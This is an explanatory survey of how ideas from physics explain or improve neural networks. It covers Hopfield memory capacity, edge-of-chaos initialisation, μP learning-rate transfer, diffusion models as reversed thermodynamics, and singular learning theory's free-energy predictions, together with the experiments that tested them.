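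Shai and others (2024) trained a small transformer on a source with three hidden states, where a belief is three probabilities that add up to 1 and can be plotted as a point in a triangle. Using a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of activations fitted to read out some quantity, they recovered the triangle almost perfectly. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) points out that they didn't test whether the network uses the directions they found. Researchers can calculate the correct forecast for every belief about this source, so they can move the activations to a different belief and check whether the network's forecast changes to match. According to the paper's subtitle, unregularized probes, which are fitted without a penalty on large weights, "favor intervention-unfaithful features". An accurate probe can therefore pick out features that don't control the forecast as the belief should. *Markovian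 Circuit Tracing* (2026) adds an untrained transformer as a null model to tests of this kind.

A network can also match the theory because somebody built it to. Coppola constructs weights that make a transformer carry out belief propagation exactly, which shows that such a transformer is possible but not that training produces one. More useful here is Coppola's third theorem, which states that a sigmoid transformer that gives exact posteriors for every input must have particular weights, with its feed-forward step adding the two incoming pieces of evidence with weights of 1 and no constant. If that is right, researchers can check whether a trained sigmoid transformer has these weights.

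### From synthetic sources to text

The equation for the lowest loss also holds for a model trained on text, where the ideal predictor is the true distribution of the next token given everything before it. But nobody can calculate that distribution, so researchers can't use it to work out what the model should predict. Feder and Urbanke's results, from sources with at most 64 symbols, show what training can achieve when there is a stable family of sources to learn. Feder and Urbanke expect a trained model not to match the ideal predictor where the training data are not fresh draws from such a family.

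Researchers can still give a text-trained model a sequence from a source they know. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) did this with hidden Markov models and found that linear probes could read the Bayesian belief from the language models' activations. But the representation that most affected predictions was a soft version of an *n-gram*, a rule that predicts the next symbol from the last few. In OLMo-2-1B, probes recovered the belief accurately, but the model apparently didn't use it at the point where the probes read it. Changing the belief there had no useful effect on the predictions, even when the researchers replaced the whole residual stream.

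Tests on ordinary questions require further assumptions. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in its context. Its average probabilities drifted for about the first five answers, which violates the martingale property, and then settled. They note that settling is necessary for the property but doesn't establish it. A model that increasingly copied its earlier answers would also settle, whatever its first answer was based on.

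*Martingale Score* (2025) applies a related condition to a model's reasoning. If a model's initial confidence in a claim predicts whether it will become more or less confident after thinking, its reasoning isn't responding only to new evidence. This test can detect a model whose reasoning strengthens its first opinion. It doesn't require a known source, but it can't show what the model should have believed.

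Researchers could get a definite standard by training a language model further on documents from a source they design, such as invented medical records in which certain diseases tend to occur together. They could calculate the Bayesian forecasts for new records, and then change the source halfway through a record, as Feder and Urbanke did. If the model adapted much faster than the Bayesian predictor for its new training data, that would be evidence against the claim that its forecasts had come to match that predictor's. The model's forecasts might still allow for the changes of subject common in ordinary text.

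## Which ideas from physics predicted how networks behave or improved them?

Researchers can sometimes use methods from physics to calculate how a network itself will behave, not just the best forecasts for its training data. They calculate what a very large network with random parts should do, and someone then simulates or trains one to check the result. The calculation can rely heavily on physics even if the network is not a physical system of the same kind.

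### How many memories fit in a Hopfield network?

In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield described a memory made of N neurons, each of which is either on (+1) or off (−1). A pattern is a list of N such values. To store several patterns, Hopfield set the connection between neurons i and j to

Jᵢⱼ = (1/N) × Σ (value of i × value of j)

where the sum runs over the stored patterns. Neurons that usually agree get a positive connection, and neurons that usually disagree get a negative one. To recall a pattern, the network starts from a damaged copy and updates one neuron at a time. The neuron multiplies the value of every other neuron by the connection between them, adds up the results, and takes the sign of the total as its new value.

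The same equations describe a *spin glass*, a disordered magnet in which some pairs of spins tend to point the same way and others in opposite ways. Its energy is minus the sum of Jᵢⱼ × sᵢ × sⱼ over all pairs, where sᵢ is the direction of spin i. In Hopfield's network, a neuron flips only if its value and its total have opposite signs. Each flip lowers this energy, so the network must eventually stop changing. The argument works only if the connection from i to j equals the one from j to i.

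This proves that the network settles somewhere, but not that it settles near a memory. Suppose it holds P random patterns and starts exactly in one of them. Each neuron's total is then a signal of strength 1 favouring the right value, plus noise from the other patterns with a standard deviation of about √(P/N). If P/N is 0.138, the noise outweighs the signal at about 0.4% of the neurons. Those neurons flip, which adds to the noise at other neurons and may flip some of those too.

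In 1985 Daniel Amit, Hanoch Gutfreund and Haim Sompolinsky used methods from the theory of spin glasses to work out where this process ends. For a network without random errors in its updates, their result comes down to one equation, with α standing for P/N:

√(2α) = erf(y)/y − (2/√π) × e^(−y²)

Here erf is a standard function for calculating bell-curve probabilities, and y measures how strong the signal is compared with the noise once the errors have spread. The proportion of wrong neurons is (1 − erf(y))/2. At α = 0.1, about 0.1% of the neurons are wrong. The right-hand side is at most 0.525, at y of about 1.51, so the equation has no solution if α is above 0.138. At that limit only 1.6% of the neurons are wrong, but with slightly more patterns the network loses all of them.

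Hopfield's simulations had already suggested a limit of about 0.15 patterns per neuron, so the calculated limit of 0.138 was hardly a prediction by itself. But the calculation also gave the number of errors at every load and implied a sudden collapse, without any adjustable constants. Later simulations gave a limit of 0.145 ± 0.009.

The calculation was not a proof. It used the *replica method*, which averages over several imaginary copies of the network, and it assumed that all the copies are equivalent. In 1986 Andrea Crisanti, Amit and Gutfreund relaxed this assumption and got 0.144, which seemed to explain why the simulations had given a higher value. But in 1994 Helmut Steffan and Reimer Kühn relaxed it in the same way and got 0.1382, almost the original value. All these values lie within the simulations' margin of error, so the closer match was never good evidence for 0.144. Charles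 Newman proved in 1988 that the network can store at least 0.056 patterns per neuron if a few errors are allowed, and Feng, Shcherbina and Tirozzi raised this bound to 0.113 in 2001.

In *Magnets, Spins, and Neurons* (2014), the philosophers Tarja Knuuttila and Andrea Loettgers argue that neuroscience took a *model template* from physics, meaning an abstract idea together with its mathematics and methods of calculation. The idea is that many simple interacting units can do something together that none of them does alone. Hopfield's network leaves out the physical causes of magnetism, but it keeps the equal influence that two spins have on each other, because the energy argument needs it. A connection between two real neurons usually runs in one direction, so the capacity of 0.138 applies to Hopfield's network and is not an estimate of what a brain can hold.

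The same methods also showed how much better a network could do. Most of the noise comes from Hopfield's simple rule for setting the connections. In 1988 Elizabeth Gardner calculated that the best possible connections could store up to two random patterns per neuron. (The later Hopfield networks that resemble attention increase the capacity by changing the energy instead.)

### Signals at the edge of chaos

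In 1988, Sompolinsky, Crisanti and Hans-Jürgen Sommers showed that a large random network with feedback goes from silence to chaotic activity when its connections become strong enough. In 2016, Ben Poole and others found a similar transition in networks that pass signals through successive layers. In *Deep Information Propagation* (2016), Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues used this transition to predict how deep a network can be and still be trained.

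Engineers set a network's weights to random numbers before training. Suppose that each layer has N neurons, and that each neuron adds up N weighted inputs and a random constant called a *bias*. It then applies the function tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The weights have variance σw²/N and the biases have variance σb². We can follow two images through the layers in three steps:

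1. Each neuron's total has many independent random terms, so it follows a bell curve. The variance of this curve settles at a fixed value, q, after a few layers.
2. Suppose that the two images give a neuron totals that differ by a small amount. Applying tanh multiplies the difference by the slope of tanh at that point. The next layer adds up N of these differences with random weights. The average squared difference is therefore multiplied by χ = σw² × (average squared slope of tanh).
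3. If c is the correlation between the two sets of totals, the average squared difference is 2q(1 − c). So each layer multiplies 1 − c by χ too.

*Mean-field theory*, which physicists developed for magnets, replaces the individual influences on each unit with their average. This replacement is exact if every layer is infinitely wide.

If χ is below 1, all images become more and more alike as they pass through the network. Physicists call this the *ordered phase*. If χ is above 1, even nearly identical images drift apart until their correlation settles at a lower value. This is the *chaotic phase*. In both phases, the correlation approaches its final value exponentially, which erases information about how similar the images were. The *depth scale* ξ is the number of layers over which the remaining distance to that value shrinks by a factor of e. In the ordered phase ξ = −1/log χ, so it is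 9.5 layers when χ is 0.9 and 99.5 layers when χ is 0.99. At the *edge of chaos*, where χ = 1, it is infinite.

Schoenholz and colleagues reasoned that a network can't learn to tell images apart if the differences between them never reach its last layer. They trained networks with 10 to 300 layers on handwritten digits and small photographs, and varied σw² from 1 to 4. Networks trained successfully if they had no more than about 6ξ layers, which is about 57 layers when χ is 0.9 and about 600 when χ is 0.99. The limit followed ξ for both sets of images, for two training methods and for different lengths of training. The theory predicted how the limit would change with σw², and the results could easily have shown no such pattern. It did not predict the factor of 6, which the researchers took from the results and could not explain.

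Another experiment tested whether very deep networks fail to train because of the size of their *gradients* or because they lose track of similarities between inputs. Gradients are the signals that travel back through the layers during training and determine how each weight should change. The number χ also controls their size. They shrink in the ordered phase and explode in the chaotic phase. The experiment used *dropout*, which switches off a random selection of activations at each training step, so two copies of one image pass through networks with different activations missing. If 1% of the activations are off and there are no biases, copies that enter a layer with a correlation of 1 leave it with a correlation of 0.99. The theory therefore implies that ξ can no longer be infinite, although the gradients can still keep a steady size. If only the size of the gradients mattered, very deep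 networks should still have trained at the right setting. But switching off 1% of the activations limited trainable networks to about 100 layers, and the limit again followed ξ.

*Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs* (Xiao, Bahri and colleagues, 2018) extended the theory to *convolutional networks*, which apply the same small grid of weights at every position in an image. The boundary between order and chaos is the same. But convolutional networks have many depth scales, one for each kind of spatial pattern. At the edge of chaos, only the scale for the most uniform patterns is infinite, so finer details still fade with depth.

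Their first attempt at very deep networks was consistent with this. They set σw² at the edge of chaos and chose random weights that preserve the length of every signal. Networks with thousands of layers then learned their training images perfectly, but deeper networks did worse on new images, and those with 2,048 layers classified only about 70% of new photographs correctly. Based on the theory, they then started with all the weight at the centre of each grid so that no pattern fades, and networks of 10,000 layers reached 99% accuracy on digits and 82% on photographs. These networks did not use shortcuts that carry a signal past a layer or steps that rescale the activations, the two devices that engineers normally add to make deep networks trainable.

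The theory correctly predicted which starting weights would make a 10,000-layer network trainable. But Xiao and colleagues found that accuracy on new images stopped improving after tens or hundreds of layers. They concluded that shortcuts and rescaling probably improve what networks learn, as well as making training easier.

### The correction for real widths

Real layers have finite width, so each one multiplies the squared difference between two images by a slightly random factor. *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks* (Caesar, 2026) uses a simple example to show why this matters. Suppose each layer multiplies the squared difference by 1.1 or 0.9 with equal probability. The average squared difference over many networks stays the same, because a few networks with many factors of 1.1 make up for the rest. But a typical network has about as many factors of 0.9 as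 of 1.1, so its squared difference shrinks by about 1% every two layers, to about 61% of its original size after 100 layers.

An engineer trains one network, so the typical value matters rather than the average over thousands. Keeping the typical value steady requires slightly larger weights than the theory for infinite width implies. Caesar calculates that, for tanh networks with a σb² of 0.05, the edge of chaos moves up by about 8/N in σw², where N is the width. At widths of 256 or more, this agreed with simulations to within their statistical error. At a width of 64, the formula gives a shift of 0.12, and the simulated shift was 0.14. The difference between typical and average values also explains why earlier researchers who calculated averages over many networks found no shift, while those who simulated individual networks found one.

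The correction has a large effect on gradients. Under the formula, in a network of width 64 at the old edge of chaos, the natural logarithm of the typical squared gradient falls by 1.68/64 per layer. After 96 layers, the typical squared gradient is e^(−2.52), or 8%, of its starting value. At the corrected edge, it is 83% of its starting value after the same number of layers.

One might expect such a difference to decide whether a network learns. Caesar trained a hundred networks of width 64 for each of several starting rules and measured their average accuracy on new handwritten digits:

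| Starting weights | 32 layers | 96 layers |
|---|---|---|
| A common rule (σw² = 1, no biases) | 94.38% | 71.3% |
| Edge of chaos for infinite width | 95.13% | 89.3% |
| Edge of chaos corrected for width 64 | 95.17% | 90.3% |

Starting near the edge of chaos helped the deeper networks a lot, though part of the gain came from a better choice of weights in the first layer. The correction itself made no clear difference to accuracy. At 96 layers, the gap was about one percentage point, with a standard error of 1.2 points. With 32 layers, the corrected networks reached a given accuracy in 159 training steps instead of 164. The prediction about signals was correct, but it had little effect on performance. For random weights that preserve lengths, the measured shift was 13 to 18% smaller than the theory predicted, and this error is unexplained.

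### Learning rates that carry over to larger models

Engineers have to choose a learning rate before they train a large model, and testing several on the full model would take too much compute. Under the usual settings, they also can't reuse the best rate from a small model, because the best rate falls as networks get wider.

A rough calculation shows why. A neuron in a network of width d adds up d products. Before training, the weights have random signs, so the products partly cancel and their total grows only as √d. Making the starting weights smaller by a factor of √d keeps the total steady. But training moves each weight in the direction that helps, so the effects of these changes add up instead of canceling, and their total grows in proportion to d. With Adam, a common training method for language models, each weight moves by roughly the learning rate at every step. If the rate is 0.001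 and the activations are about 1, one step can change a neuron's total by about 0.256 at a width of 256 and 4.096 at a width of 4,096. Dividing the learning rate by 16 gives the wider network the same change as the narrower one.

Greg Yang and Edward Hu worked this out for every kind of layer in 2021. Their rules, known as the *maximal update parametrisation* or μP, let each layer change as much as possible without the network becoming unstable at infinite width. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) describes a surprising result of this analysis, which is that every rule that keeps the network stable and lets it learn leads to one of two kinds of infinitely wide network. In one kind, the network's output changes during training, but the activations for a given input hardly do. In the other, which μP gives, the activations change as well,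 so the network can learn new ways to represent its inputs.

μP shares with physics a way of handling scale, though no magnet or gas corresponds to it. Simon and colleagues compare it to the *Reynolds number*, which determines whether a fluid flows smoothly or turbulently through a pipe. The number is the fluid's density times its speed times the pipe's width, divided by the fluid's viscosity. An engineer can therefore study a pipe by building one half as wide and pumping the same fluid through it twice as fast. μP similarly specifies what else to change when a network's width changes, so that a small network remains a good guide to a large one.

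These rules predict that the best learning rate for a small model, once rescaled, will be close to the best for a large one. In 2022 Yang, Hu and others tuned a model with 40 million weights and used the settings for a model with 6.7 billion. The large model beat the published results of a GPT-3 model of the same size, and the tuning took 7% as much computation as training the large model. *GQA-μP* (2026) adapts the rules to a form of attention in which several heads share their keys and values. The variance of the best learning rate across model sizes was 1.34 with standard settings and 0.0475 with μP. It fell to 0.0055 when the researchers also adjusted *weight decay*, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each step.

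The original theory seems to fall short on weight decay. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites findings that the method works mainly early in training, and that engineers have to adjust weight decay to make it work for longer. *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training* (2026) argues for carrying over an *effective* learning rate, which also depends on weight decay, instead of the learning rate itself. This makes sense if training depends on how much each step changes the direction of the weights, because weight decay shrinks the weights, and a step of the same size turns a shorter weight vector more.

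Mathematical proof has also lagged behind practice. According to *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026), Hayou gave the first formal proof that the best learning rate carries over between widths in 2026, and it covers only linear networks. The older theory describes the limit of infinite width, but real models are far too narrow for that limit to apply, given how much data they are trained on. Simon and colleagues point out that the method is useful only if the best settings stop changing at widths that are practical to train. Experiments suggest that they often do, and researchers have only begun to explain why.

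### Running diffusion backwards

A drop of ink in water spreads until the water is evenly grey, and nobody has seen it gather back into a drop. In *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics*, Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues (2015) slowly turned images into random noise, much as ink spreads through water, and trained a network to reverse the process. The trained network can then produce a new image from fresh noise. Later versions of these *diffusion models* became a leading way to generate pictures and sound.

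The *forward process* involves no learning. Each step shrinks all the pixel values slightly and adds a little bell-curve noise. For example, a step can multiply each value by √0.99 and add noise with a variance of 0.01. After 100 steps, about 60% of each original value remains, and after 1,000 steps less than 1% does.

The *reverse process* starts from pure noise and removes a little of it at each step. Many slightly less noisy images could have produced a given noisy image. A result that William Feller published in 1949 implies that these possibilities also follow a bell curve if the steps are small enough, so the network only has to supply the curve's centre and spread. This wouldn't work with large steps. If a pixel is always either +1 or −1, and its value after the noise is exactly 0, the original was equally likely to be either, and no bell curve describes those two possibilities.

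Training is simple because the researchers add the noise themselves and therefore know the original values. After about 100 steps, the value of such a pixel is 0.6 times the original plus 0.8 times the noise. Suppose this noisy value is 0.5. By Bayes' rule, the original was +1 with probability 0.72, so its average value is 0.44. If a network must guess the original and the penalty is the square of its error, the guess with the lowest average penalty is also 0.44. In this way, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues reduced learning a distribution of images to *regression*, the ordinary statistical task of predicting a number.

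Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues used thermodynamics to design their model. In 1997 Christopher Jarzynski had proved that one can calculate the difference in free energy between two states of a system by averaging over many fast, wasteful transitions between them, with the rare efficient ones counting for more. They used the same idea to calculate how probable an image is under their model. They average, over many runs of the forward process, how likely the reverse process is to retrace the run compared with how likely the forward process was to produce it. A physical process wastes less free energy if it goes slowly, and similarly the training objective becomes exact in the limit of very small steps. This objective is also a variational free energy, with the noisy versions of the image as the unknowns. The forward process fixes the distribution over these unknowns, so training adjusts the model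 rather than the distribution.

None of this requires the image to have a temperature or exchange heat, because Jarzynski's result follows from the probabilities of sequences of random steps. These probabilities work the same way whether the steps are collisions between molecules or additions in a computer. In a physical experiment, someone has to check that the molecules meet the theorem's conditions, but the designers of a diffusion model can write a program that meets them. They can also use a network trained on many images to steer every step backwards, which is impossible with the ink.

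The theorems guarantee that a good reverse process exists, but a given network may still fail to learn one, so Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues had to test the method. They trained a model on strings of zeros with a pulse at every fifth place, and the strings it generated had exactly this form. They also trained models on handwritten digits, small photographs and pictures of tree bark.

In *Stochastic Thermodynamics of Score Matching in Diffusion Models*, Ding, Quan and Tu (2026) define the *entropy production* of a run of the forward process as the logarithm of the ratio of the run's probability to the probability that the trained model would produce it in reverse. They prove that the average entropy production is proportional to the usual training loss. They also prove a *fluctuation theorem*, which states that the average of e^(−entropy production) is exactly 1.

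The fluctuation theorem cannot distinguish good models from bad ones. Suppose half of the training images show cats and half show dogs, but a model generates cats 90% of the time. In the simplest case, the entropy production is log(0.5/0.9) = −0.59 for a cat and log(0.5/0.1) = 1.61 for a dog. The average of e^(−entropy production) is 0.5 × 1.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 1, and it would still be 1 if the model generated cats 99% of the time. The probabilities of the training images cancel, leaving only the sum of the model's probabilities, which is always 1. Ding and colleagues tested models that neglected some groups in their training data, and the theorem held for all of them, however severe the neglect.

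The variance of the entropy production is more useful than its average. It is 0 for a perfect model and 1.21 in the example with cats and dogs, and in the experiments it rose as the neglect became worse. Two models with nearly the same average could have very different variances, so the variance can reveal a fault that the training loss does not show. The physics gave researchers a reason to look at this quantity, although it can also be defined without physics, as the variance of the logarithm of a ratio of two probabilities, and quantum information theorists already use a similar one.

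### Standards for a mechanics of learning

Simon and colleagues argued in April 2026 that results like μP are the beginnings of a general theory, which they call *learning mechanics*. They set seven standards for it. The theory should start from the basic equations of training and make quantitative statements that simple experiments can check. It should describe the training process, the activations and the final weights together, though not in every detail. It should also be easy to grasp, useful to engineers and explicit about where it stops working.

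A proof that attention minimises a free energy does not meet the requirement of experimental checks, because no experiment on a network could contradict it. Edge-of-chaos theory does meet it, but the theory describes networks before training and is far from a unified account of everything.

One of the paper's examples comes closer to describing training itself. In a valley of the loss with constant curvature λ, each step of gradient descent at learning rate η multiplies the distance to the bottom by 1 − ηλ. If η is 0.1 and λ is 19, the factor is −0.9, so the network jumps from side to side but gets closer. If λ is 21, the factor is −1.1 and each jump is larger than the last. The jumps grow whenever the curvature exceeds 2/η, which is 20 here. When researchers trained networks on all their data at once, the largest curvature rose to about 2/η and hovered there, but the loss continued to fall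 over time. Later work explained this by taking into account that the curvature varies from place to place, and that the jumps push the network towards places where it is lower. The theory's quantitative predictions of the path of the weights closely matched experiments. Nobody has yet explained quantitatively why the curvature rises in the first place in realistic networks.

Simon and colleagues also try to make testable many theorists' assumption that a real network is a rough approximation to an infinitely large one, much as a weather model's grid approximates continuous air. On this view, finite size saves money but generally makes the network worse. They write that a general benefit of finite size would refute the assumption if nothing else could provide the same benefit. This would be hard to show, because it requires ruling out every other way of getting the benefit. It would be easier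 to refute a version of the assumption that predicted how quickly a particular measurement approaches its limit as networks grow.

In *Quick paper review*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, the reviewer welcomes the paper as an overview but finds its title too confident. The reviewer objects that most of the research explains facts people already knew, and reports hearing from engineers that academic theories of this kind have not helped them with language models. The reviewer accepts rules like μP as a notable exception, but adds that people can also find them by experiment or with simple models. For example, the comparison of networks with widths of 256 and 4,096 gives the right rule for the hidden layers using a Reynolds-style comparison of sizes and no advanced mathematics. The rule's success therefore only weakly supports the more elaborate theory.

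The complaint that the theory only explains known facts applies only partly to the older cases. Hopfield had a rough estimate of his network's capacity before anyone calculated it. But Schoenholz and colleagues' limit on dropout and Xiao and colleagues' method for training 10,000-layer networks came from the theory before the experiments.

Simon and colleagues concede that theory plays little part in the daily work of training networks. They expect "local theories" of particular components to become useful long before anyone has a theory of a whole language model. They also name results that would show real progress, such as predicting the exponents in the formulas that describe how a large model's loss falls with size, data and computing power. No theory can reliably do this for realistic networks. A theory that predicted the exponents before the models were trained would be hard to dismiss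 as an explanation after the fact.

A commenter on the review suggests looking for the missing theory in the data. If sophisticated theories of training have so little connection to the best models, perhaps those models work because of the structure of the text they learn from. The reviewer answers that data can't be the whole explanation, because a rock would learn nothing from the same text. Simon and colleagues want a theory of both the data and the network, and they regard *singular learning theory*, which studies the geometry of the loss, as another route to that goal.

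The reviewer's other objection is that learning mechanics deals with quantities such as correlations, curvatures and learning rates, and doesn't aim to identify the algorithm that a particular network has learned. Simon and colleagues agree, and leave that task to researchers who study the internals of trained networks. For example, an engineer can use the depth scale to predict that a network with 300 layers won't learn to recognise digits, but not to find out how a network with 30 layers that does learn tells a 3 from an 8.

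## Does the free energy of a network's weights predict how it learns?

Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for Bayesian statistics, also centres on a free energy. Here free energy is a statistical quantity, and a theorem describes how it changes as the amount of data grows.

The theory treats a network's weights as the unknowns in a Bayesian problem. We start with a prior over all possible weights w and then observe n training examples. If L(w) is the average negative log probability that the network with weights w gives to the right answers, then the probability of all the answers is e^(−n × L(w)). The free energy is

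Fₙ = −log(average of e^(−n × L(w)) over the prior)

The free energy is the negative log of the evidence (or marginal likelihood), which we called the surprise in the farmer's example. We can also calculate it for a single region of weights. If one region's free energy is 3 lower than another's, its posterior probability is e³, or about 20, times as high.

For the region around a solution, Watanabe proved that when n is large,

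Fₙ ≈ n × loss + λ × log n

The remaining terms grow more slowly than log n, if at all. λ is the *learning coefficient*, or the *local* learning coefficient when it describes one solution. It measures how quickly the volume of nearby, almost equally good weights shrinks as we tolerate less extra loss. If the extra loss must be below ε, this volume is roughly proportional to ε^λ.

Suppose a network has two weights, and moving them by a and b from the solution adds a² + b² to the loss. The weights with an extra loss below ε fill a disc of area πε, so λ is 1. If the extra loss is (a + b)² instead, equal and opposite changes cancel out, so these weights fill a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, and λ is ½. A direction in which the loss rises as the fourth power adds ¼ to λ, and a direction that doesn't change the loss adds nothing. In a classical statistical model with d parameters, λ is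 d/2. Neural networks usually have a lower λ because many changes to their weights have no effect. Statisticians call such models *singular*.

The log n appears because weights with an extra loss far above 1/n contribute almost nothing to the average. The rest fill a volume proportional to (1/n)^λ, and the negative logarithm of that is λ × log n.

### A crossover that could fail to happen

Suppose one solution has a loss of 0.110 and a λ of 10, and another has a loss of 0.100 and a λ of 30. With 10,000 examples, their free energies are about 1,192 and 1,276, so almost all the posterior probability is on the first solution. With 40,000 examples they are 4,506 and 4,318, and almost all of it is on the second. The two are equal when

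0.010 × n = 20 × log n

which happens at about 19,800 examples. The change is sudden. At 19,300 examples the odds are about 80 to 1 in favour of the first solution, and at 20,300 they are about 100 to 1 in favour of the second.

Unlike the proof that attention minimises a free energy, this calculation gives a prediction about a particular network that could turn out to be false. Once we know the losses and coefficients, we can test it by sampling from the posterior at different values of n and checking whether the crossover occurs at the predicted value. The main uncertainty in the prediction comes from the terms the formula leaves out. If those terms added 10 to the second solution's free energy, the crossover would occur at about 20,900 examples.

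### Measuring the learning coefficient

Exact learning coefficients are hard to calculate. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) gives only upper limits for some solutions of quite simple networks, because an earlier formula does not directly apply to them. For larger networks, researchers use an estimate from *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023). They start from the trained weights and move them in random steps, with one pull toward lower loss and another back toward the starting point. The estimate of λ is the average rise in loss multiplied by n/log n, where n is the number of training examples. With a million examples, n/log n is about 72,400, so an average rise of 0.0005 gives a λ of about 36.

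Lau and colleagues tested the method on more than 500 *deep linear networks*, whose layers only multiply and add. The true coefficients of these networks are known, and the estimates matched them closely in networks with up to 100 million weights. This is good evidence that the method works on deep linear networks, although they had to adjust the size of the random steps for each range of network sizes. They have not proved that the extra force leaves the coefficient unchanged.

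The researchers then trained an image classifier, ResNet18, with different settings. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum (which carries part of each step over to the next) all led to a lower estimated λ and better accuracy on new images. The training loss fell to zero in most of the runs, so it could not have been used to detect this pattern. However, the formula for the free energy doesn't include learning rate, batch size or momentum, so the result does not follow from the theorem.

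### From a pentagon to a hexagon

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) tested the crossover in a network small enough to analyse exactly. The network's input is a list of six numbers, all but one of them zero. It is trained to compress the list into two numbers and then reconstruct it. Its weights assign each of the six positions in the list an arrow in a plane, and in many of the solutions the arrows point to the corners of a regular polygon.

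The pentagon, which leaves out one input, has a loss of 0.06874 and a λ of 7. The hexagon has a loss of 0.04819 and a λ of 8.5. Its λ is 1.5 higher because the sixth arrow and its bias fix three more numbers, each adding ½.

If we use only the loss and λ, the crossover should come at about 445 examples. Chen and colleagues also estimated the constant terms, assuming these come mainly from the prior, which favours short arrows. This raised the prediction to 601. When they sampled from the posterior, using ten random datasets of each size, the crossover to the hexagon came between 600 and 700 examples.

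The change could have come at 100 examples or at 5,000, so the prediction is a success for the theory. The close match with 601 is less impressive, because the constant terms moved the prediction by a third and the researchers acknowledge that nobody understands these terms well.

They also trained the network with SGD on 1,000 examples, starting with the arrows close to a square. In several runs the loss stayed level for a long time, then dropped suddenly as the arrangement changed, for example from a square to a pentagon. The estimated λ rose with each drop.

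These *training-time transitions* resemble the crossover in the theorem, but they happened with the same 1,000 examples, whereas a *Bayesian transition* happens as the number of examples grows. By the researchers' formula, the hexagon has about 1,700 times the posterior probability of the pentagon at 1,000 examples, yet they never saw a training run move from the pentagon to the hexagon. They suggest that the two solutions may be far apart or separated by weights with a high loss. Either could stop SGD, which has to get from one solution to the other in small steps, but wouldn't matter for the posterior, which covers all the weights at once.

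Chen and colleagues therefore propose a weaker connection, the *Bayesian antecedent hypothesis*. Under this hypothesis, whenever training jumps from one solution to another, the posterior also moves between the same two solutions at some number of examples n. A jump to a solution with lower loss, λ and constant terms would refute it, because that solution would have the lower free energy at every n. Most of the jumps they observed fit the hypothesis. Two were inconclusive because the posterior would move at an n too small for the formula to be reliable.

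### Stages in the training of language models

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tracked the estimated λ of a language model with about 3 million weights. They divided its training into five stages at the points where λ briefly levelled off, and then looked for changes in the model:

| Training steps | What changed |
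|---|---|
| 0–900 | The model learned which token usually follows the current one |
| 900–6,500 | It learned common short phrases and began to use the tokens' positions |
| 6,500–8,500 | Some heads began to attend to the previous token |
| 8,500–17,000 | Other heads learned to find an earlier copy of the current token and use what followed it |
| After 17,000 | No significant change found |

λ is useful because it can point to such changes even when no one knows what to look for. But the researchers chose the boundaries first and then searched for changes with many measures, and a network early in training is always changing. In a stricter test, people who don't know the boundaries would date the changes, and researchers would then check whether those dates fall closer to the real boundaries than to randomly chosen ones. Although the title uses the word "drives", Hoogland and colleagues leave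 it to future work to establish that changes in λ cause changes in the model. They also describe the link between Bayesian transitions and stages of training as an analogy.

The analogy doesn't cover everything they found. In the usual Bayesian transition λ rises, but in the third stage it fell. It also fell for a long time in a second transformer, trained to fit linear formulas, as many weights in its last layers shrank to zero. At the same loss, a simpler solution with a lower λ has lower free energy at every n, so the formula can't explain why training reached it late. Hoogland and colleagues call this an open problem. The measurements are also less certain here, because λ is defined only at a minimum of the loss and a network in the middle of training is not at one.

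### Newer tests

Grokking raises the same question about timing. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) treats memorising and generalising as competing solutions and derives exact formulas for λ in some shallow networks. If both solutions have the same training loss, their free energies differ by the difference in λ times log n. With 10,000 examples and a λ lower by 20, the generalising solution would have a free energy 184 lower, so a Bayesian learner would choose it immediately. A network that groks has the same examples from the start but memorises them first. The theory could therefore explain which solution training ends with, but not the delay.

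To explain the delay, we need a rule for how fast training moves between solutions. In chemistry, under the Arrhenius equation, reactions slow exponentially as the energy barrier rises. In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, Lakkapragada (2025) tested a similar rule, based on free energy, on grokking and on the model with six inputs. Lakkapragada also measured how λ grows with task difficulty in several kinds of small networks. Some experiments reproduced known scaling laws, while others deviated from the theory.

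A test on a much larger language model raises doubts about the measurements. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, studied Pythia-1B, which has a billion weights, at 154 points in its training. They first used interventions to find the parts of the model that compute which closing bracket should come next. They found these parts without using λ, so they could check independently whether the shape of the loss reveals them.

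They found that under the usual settings, the random wandering moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions. When they made the extra force strong enough to prevent this, the estimate reflected only that force. Earlier estimates for large models may therefore not describe the region around the trained weights.

Ji and colleagues instead restricted the weights to values that left the predictions unchanged. They found that when the loss around a part of the model became more sharply curved, removing that part usually had a larger effect. The median correlation between the change in curvature and the change in effect was 0.51, though much of it came from a trend shared by the whole model. Curvature is also a standard measure that does not require singular learning theory. A count of the directions in which a part's weights are constrained, which is closer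 to λ, was more specific to each part, but it did not track the growth of the bracket-matching parts after they had formed.

### Does gradient descent sample from the posterior?

The theorem would apply directly to trained networks if SGD sampled randomly from the posterior. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) explains when it would. *Langevin dynamics*, which moves downhill with the right amount of added noise, eventually samples from a Gibbs distribution. SGD would do the same if the noise from its random batches were equally strong in every direction and at every point. Even then, it would sample from the posterior only at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 10, n examples would count as n/10, and the crossover at 19,800 examples would move to about 198,000.

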